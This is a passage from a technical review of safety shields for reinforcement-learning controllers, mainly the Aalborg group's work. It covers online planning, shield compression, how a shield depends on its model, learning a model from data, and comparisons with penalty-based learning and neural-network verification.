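Splitting a problem by area instead of by controller has brought smaller gains. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, consider a single agent that can't observe its exact state. They divide its world into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. In a 16 by 16 maze, this reduced computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. In a 20 by 20 maze, the computation timed out with a single shield but took 1,605 seconds with the divided one. In the smallest maze, dividing the problem was slightly slower. Carr and colleagues describe the Aalborg work as complementary to theirs.

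### Planning while the machine runs

Computing a decision for every possible state is wasteful if the machine will visit only a few of them. An *online* method plans as the machine runs, looking a short way ahead from its current state. Larsen's group tried this in 2016 on a model of the floor heating in a real family house with 11 rooms. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the valve in each room to open or closed, which gives 2,048 possible combinations each time. When the group used UPPAAL Stratego to learn a long plan in advance, the plan had sensible settings only for the first two periods and left the heating off after that.

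The online version planned only 45 minutes ahead, using the current temperatures and the weather forecast, and made a new plan every 15 minutes. Three periods still allow 8.6 billion sequences of settings, so the researchers divided the valves into a group of five and a group of six, and optimised each group while holding the other fixed. In simulations of three days, this controller provided similar comfort to one that tried all 2,048 settings for the next period, and needed about a tenth of the computing time. Splitting the valves is a heuristic, though, and may miss the best overall plan.

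A later demonstrator connected the method to real valves and a simulated house. In *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, Agesen, Larsen and colleagues compared the new controller with the existing one, which opens a valve whenever a room is too cold. They measured discomfort by the squared difference between actual and desired temperatures, weighted by the importance of each room. Across five weather scenarios, the new controller reduced this measure by 38 to 52 per cent and used 2 to 12 per cent less energy. They also mention an earlier controller for the same house, computed entirely in advance in about 20 hours. Hasrat et al. have since used Stratego's online planning for heat pumps, taking future electricity prices into account.

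These heating studies optimised comfort and cost, and the 2016 study and its demonstrator did not compute a shield. A short plan cannot generally replace a shield because, as with the bouncing ball, failure may become inevitable long before it comes within the planner's horizon. An online method can find a good action among the safe ones, but something else has to establish which actions are safe over an unlimited time.

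Speed is another obstacle. A heating controller has 15 minutes to compute a response, but Larsen warned in 2019 that online computation may be too slow for power electronics or cruise control, which can require a response within milliseconds. His group has computed shields in advance for these and other systems.

### Storing the finished shield

A shield computed in advance must fit in the memory of the device that uses it. According to Larsen, even moderately sized systems can produce strategies that take up gigabytes, while the controller may be a small embedded chip. A neural network could store a strategy compactly, but he notes that it may easily destroy the safety guarantee because it only approximates the strategy.

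Larsen's group uses decision trees to make strategies smaller. A tree tests conditions on the state, such as whether the velocity is below 3, and each path ends in a set of allowed actions. In the version that Ashok and colleagues developed with Larsen, a path may end only in actions that are safe for every state that leads down it, so the smaller strategy remains safe even where it differs from the original. This made the strategies about a hundred times smaller in two case studies, one of them the car-following problem.

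Coshy comes with a newer algorithm called CAAP, which preserves the shield exactly. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so CAAP merges them into larger rectangular regions. It grows each region from one cell, extending it in one direction at a time. Each extension must contain only cells with the same allowed actions, must not overlap a finished region, and must not cut an existing region into pieces that would need more than one rectangle. CAAP then converts the regions into a decision tree.

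Brorholt and colleagues report that CAAP reduced the ball's shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, the boost converter's from 136,800 to 571, and a simple random-walk game's from 40,000 to 60. CAAP chooses greedily, so it may not find the smallest possible set of regions, but the resulting shields are small enough for many embedded devices.

CAAP merges cells only after the shield is complete, so it doesn't shorten the computation. For the ball, it adds 53 seconds to the 218 spent computing the shield, for a total of 271. Changing the coordinates first reduces both the computation time and the size of the shield. With energy in place of height, Coshy computed a shield of 1,300 cells in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 regions. CAAP would not help with the central shield of the ten-car platoon, because the computation would never produce a finished grid to compress.

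## Dependence on the model, compared with end-to-end learning and neural-network verification

Making a shield easier to compute doesn't help if the machine behaves differently from its model. Könighofer, Bloem and their coauthors, who develop shields themselves, list this drawback first. They write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the world model. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield won't keep the drone out of it.

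The bouncing ball shows how small such an error can be. In the model, the ball keeps at least 0.85 of its speed when it bounces. A ball that lands at 11 metres per second therefore leaves the floor at 9.35 or more, and rises to at least

$$\frac{9.35^2}{2\times 9.81}\approx 4.46\ \text{metres},$$

where the player can still hit it. Suppose the floor is softer than the modeller believed and the real factor is 0.80. The ball then leaves the floor at 8.8 metres per second and reaches only 3.95 metres, so the player can never hit it again. The abstraction contains no transition for this bounce, and the algorithm never checked where it leads.

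More sample points would not help, because every simulation would use the same wrong factor. For the same reason, a million simulated runs without a failure are no evidence against this kind of error.

In a 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues from Larsen's group defend the assumption of a model as realistic, because models typically come "from first principles" and can represent uncertainty as random outcomes. In their oil pump example, the exact oil consumption is unknown, so the model adds a random variation to the expected amount. The shield ignores probabilities, so for safety the modeller needs to know only the range of this variation.

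This is convincing for the ball's flight, which follows from the law of gravity. But the rebound factor is a property of one particular ball and floor, and somebody has to measure it. The modeller could allow for error by widening the range, but that gives the environment more power in the safety game. Extending the range down to 0.80 would give it too much. Suppose the player hits the ball just as it rises through 4 metres at speed $u$, and the hit is as weak as the model allows. The 2023 equations then imply that from one landing to the next, the square of the landing speed changes by

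$$-0.75u^2+7.2u-28.1,$$

which is negative for every $u$. Even a perfectly timed player would lose energy at each bounce, so no shield would exist. A cautious guess is therefore not enough here, and the modeller has to find out whether 0.80 can really occur.

### Learning the model from data

Larsen and two of his 2023 coauthors have since worked on the case where part of the model is missing, which they describe in their 2026 paper as typical of reinforcement learning. In the method of Brorholt and colleagues, a program counts how often each action leads to each next state while the agent explores, turns the counts into an interval for each probability, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95 per cent probability, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action passes,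 the shield allows those nearly as safe as the safest one.

In one of the five test environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Computed from the learned model | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Computed from the true model | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The learned model was good enough for safety, but the agent earned less than half of the reward it could earn under the true model. The learned model worked less well in an aircraft environment, where 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe and the shield mostly had no action that passed the test. Brorholt and colleagues explain that rarely visited states look dangerous because their intervals are wide, which can force the agent to stay on a mediocre route it already knows.

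Learning the model also carries risk, because in about one training step in twenty the agent picks an action at random, possibly one the shield forbids. When the researchers limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two environments.

None of this would correct the rebound factor. The program learns how likely each transition is, but the user must still specify which transitions are possible. The new method therefore learns the part of the model that the earlier Aalborg shields did not need.

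Researchers outside Aalborg have tried to learn both parts. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. They computed Clopper-Pearson intervals, the kind UPPAAL uses, and built shields that are safe for every model within those intervals. These shields met the required safety level in tests, and a theorem guarantees it with 95 per cent confidence. Shields built from a single best estimate of each probability often missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes. The interval-based shields were overcautious when data was scarce, and with too few samples the program could not construct one.

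Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that a transition that never appears in the data may still be possible, however large the sample. To rule it out, they assume that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. No such minimum is known for a physical machine. If one bounce in 10,000 is too weak, a sample of 20,000 bounces will still contain no weak ones about 14 per cent of the time.

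*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) treats the vision problem similarly. It takes a shield designed for an agent that knows the true state and adapts it for an agent that perceives the state with errors. The error rates need to be known only to within an interval. This brings the vision system into the model, but the intervals must cover the error rates that occur in use, and the computation reaches its limits on some benchmarks.

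### Penalties instead of a shield

End-to-end learning trains a single controller for the whole task, including safety, usually with a penalty for each failure. It needs no explicit list of transitions. But a controller trained in simulation still depends on the simulator, and one trained on the real machine has accidents while it learns.

A penalty for failure does not always stop a learner from choosing a risky strategy. If a run fails with probability $p$ and a failure adds $d$ points, the expected penalty is $pd$, and a learner that minimises its average score will accept any risk that saves it more than that. With a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop, a strategy that fails once in 200 runs has an expected penalty of 5, so it beats the safe strategy if it saves six hits per run. A larger penalty makes this risk unattractive, but the learner has to experience a failure before the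 penalty affects it. In 12,000 training runs, it will probably never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

The 2023 experiments fit this account, since higher penalties reduced violations but did not guarantee safety. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues report that a controller trained with a penalty of 1,000 used about 48 hits in two minutes and was still unsafe. Controllers trained under a shield in the group's other experiments needed about 37. Safety does not seem to have required more hits here, perhaps because the shielded learner had fewer states to explore. According to the 2023 paper, the shielded learner's strategy was also simpler and its training converged faster.

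Adding the shield after training is a poor substitute for training with it. In the car-following problem, post-shielding led to a much higher penalty. The shield made 13.5 corrections on average, which rose to 17.4 when it always chose the lowest-penalty safe action. This may have been because each such correction left the car close to the next dangerous situation.

Könighofer and colleagues also found a case where shielding barely reduced the final reward. They trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded drone never collided, and it learned in a fraction of the time it needed without a shield. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. In their second experiment, wind could push the drone into a building. A shield that tolerated no risk sent it on a long detour, and the final reward was lower than with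 shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent.

The platoon of ten cars is the clearest case of a learner gaining from danger. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues compared their shielded controllers with unshielded ones trained by MAPPO, a leading algorithm for training several neural-network controllers together. The score is the sum of the gaps between the cars plus any penalties for crashes, and lower is better. The best MAPPO policy scored 16,854 and the shielded one 26,435. If each of the nine controlled cars adds its gap once a second for 100 seconds, the average gap was about 19 metres for MAPPO and 29 for the shielded cars. The researchers inspected the MAPPO policy and found that the cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Many other MAPPO policies scored over 100,000 even at the end of training, mainly because of crash penalties.

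Ten metres per car is only a rough estimate of the extra distance that safety requires, because the two groups of cars also learned in different ways. The shielded cars learned one at a time, starting at the front, and each minimised only its own gap. This order is possible because the shields rule out collisions from behind, so a car's situation does not depend on the cars that follow it. When the researchers instead trained one policy for all nine cars under the same shields, it did only slightly better than choosing safe actions at random, which had a cost of 71,871. The learning method therefore made a bigger difference than the ten metres.

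The chemical plant example leads to a similar conclusion. The shielded controllers spent 172 on outside supplies, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy. But a single policy trained for the whole plant under the same shields spent 292. The advantage seems to come from training the units separately, which the shields helped make possible, rather than from blocking unsafe actions itself.

The researchers who developed the shield chose and ran all these baselines. They left MAPPO at its default settings for the platoon and tuned the safety penalty by doubling it from 100 until safety began to worsen, which gave 1,600 for the cars and 25,600 for the plant. A MAPPO specialist might have obtained better results. The paper also reports no run of MAPPO under the shields, which would have shown more directly how much the shields reduce performance.

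### Proving a finished network safe

Neural-network verification takes a controller that has already been trained and tries to prove something about it. For a network $N$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the claim is

$$\forall x\in X.\ N(x)\in Y.$$

A typical tool passes the input set through the network layer by layer and computes bounds on each neuron's output. If the final bounds lie inside $Y$, the tool has proved the claim. Otherwise it divides the problem into smaller cases or looks for an input that violates the claim. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so the work may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

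*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition whose benchmarks include networks from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Difficulty also depends on the claim and the input set, and the tools did not necessarily solve every case. The proofs also have a small modelling gap, because many tools assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a computer running the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that this can change the verdict in borderline cases.

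Proving a claim about a network's individual outputs doesn't establish that the machine it controls stays safe over time. A network may always brake when the car ahead is close, but whether this prevents a crash depends on how quickly its own car slows down. A safety proof therefore also needs equations for the car's motion. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands, uses the equations to bound the states that follow, and repeats this for each time step. The bounds are usually a little too wide, and the excess can accumulate over the steps.

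A separate competition covers such closed-loop problems. The 2026 round had four tools and 12 benchmarks, and Christian Schilling, one of Larsen's coauthors on shielding, took part with JuliaReach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these results for CORA, a tool from Munich:

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
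| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved in 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided after 95 s |

In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds grew until they were useless. The two navigation networks are the same size, yet one took about 180 times as long to verify. The faster one to verify had trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, so engineers can speed up verification by training networks with verification in mind.

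The quadrotor has too many variables for the Aalborg grid method, since dividing each of its 12 variables into just ten intervals would give a trillion cells. CORA can handle the quadrotor because it follows one fixed controller from a small set of starting states for five seconds. A shield covers every safe state in the grid, for an unlimited time and for any controller that obeys it. The computation needed to build a shield does not depend on the network's size. Engineers can retrain the network and keep the shield, whereas a verified network needs a new proof after every change.

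Neural-network verification can sometimes cover unlimited time too, using a second function that certifies the controller's behaviour. The VNN-COMP benchmarks of this kind use small networks of 275 to about 4,000 parameters.

The objection about models applies to both approaches. A closed-loop proof for cruise control fails if the real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones, just as a shield would. Network verification helps a little with vision because it can prove that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the original classification was right.

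The two methods could also work together. Larsen's warning was that storing a strategy as a neural network "may easily destroy the guarantee of safety". In some state, the network might pick an action that the strategy forbids, and verification could in principle exclude this. For each cell $C$ with allowed actions $\nu(C)$, a tool would have to prove that

$$\forall x\in C.\ N(x)\in\nu(C).$$

These proofs need no equations of motion, because the shield already accounts for what each action leads to. The compressed shield for the ball has 2,972 regions, so verifying the network, which has only a few inputs, would take at most that many proofs. If the proofs succeed and the shield is sound for the model, the network would be safe in the model indefinitely, and the device would not have to store the shield.
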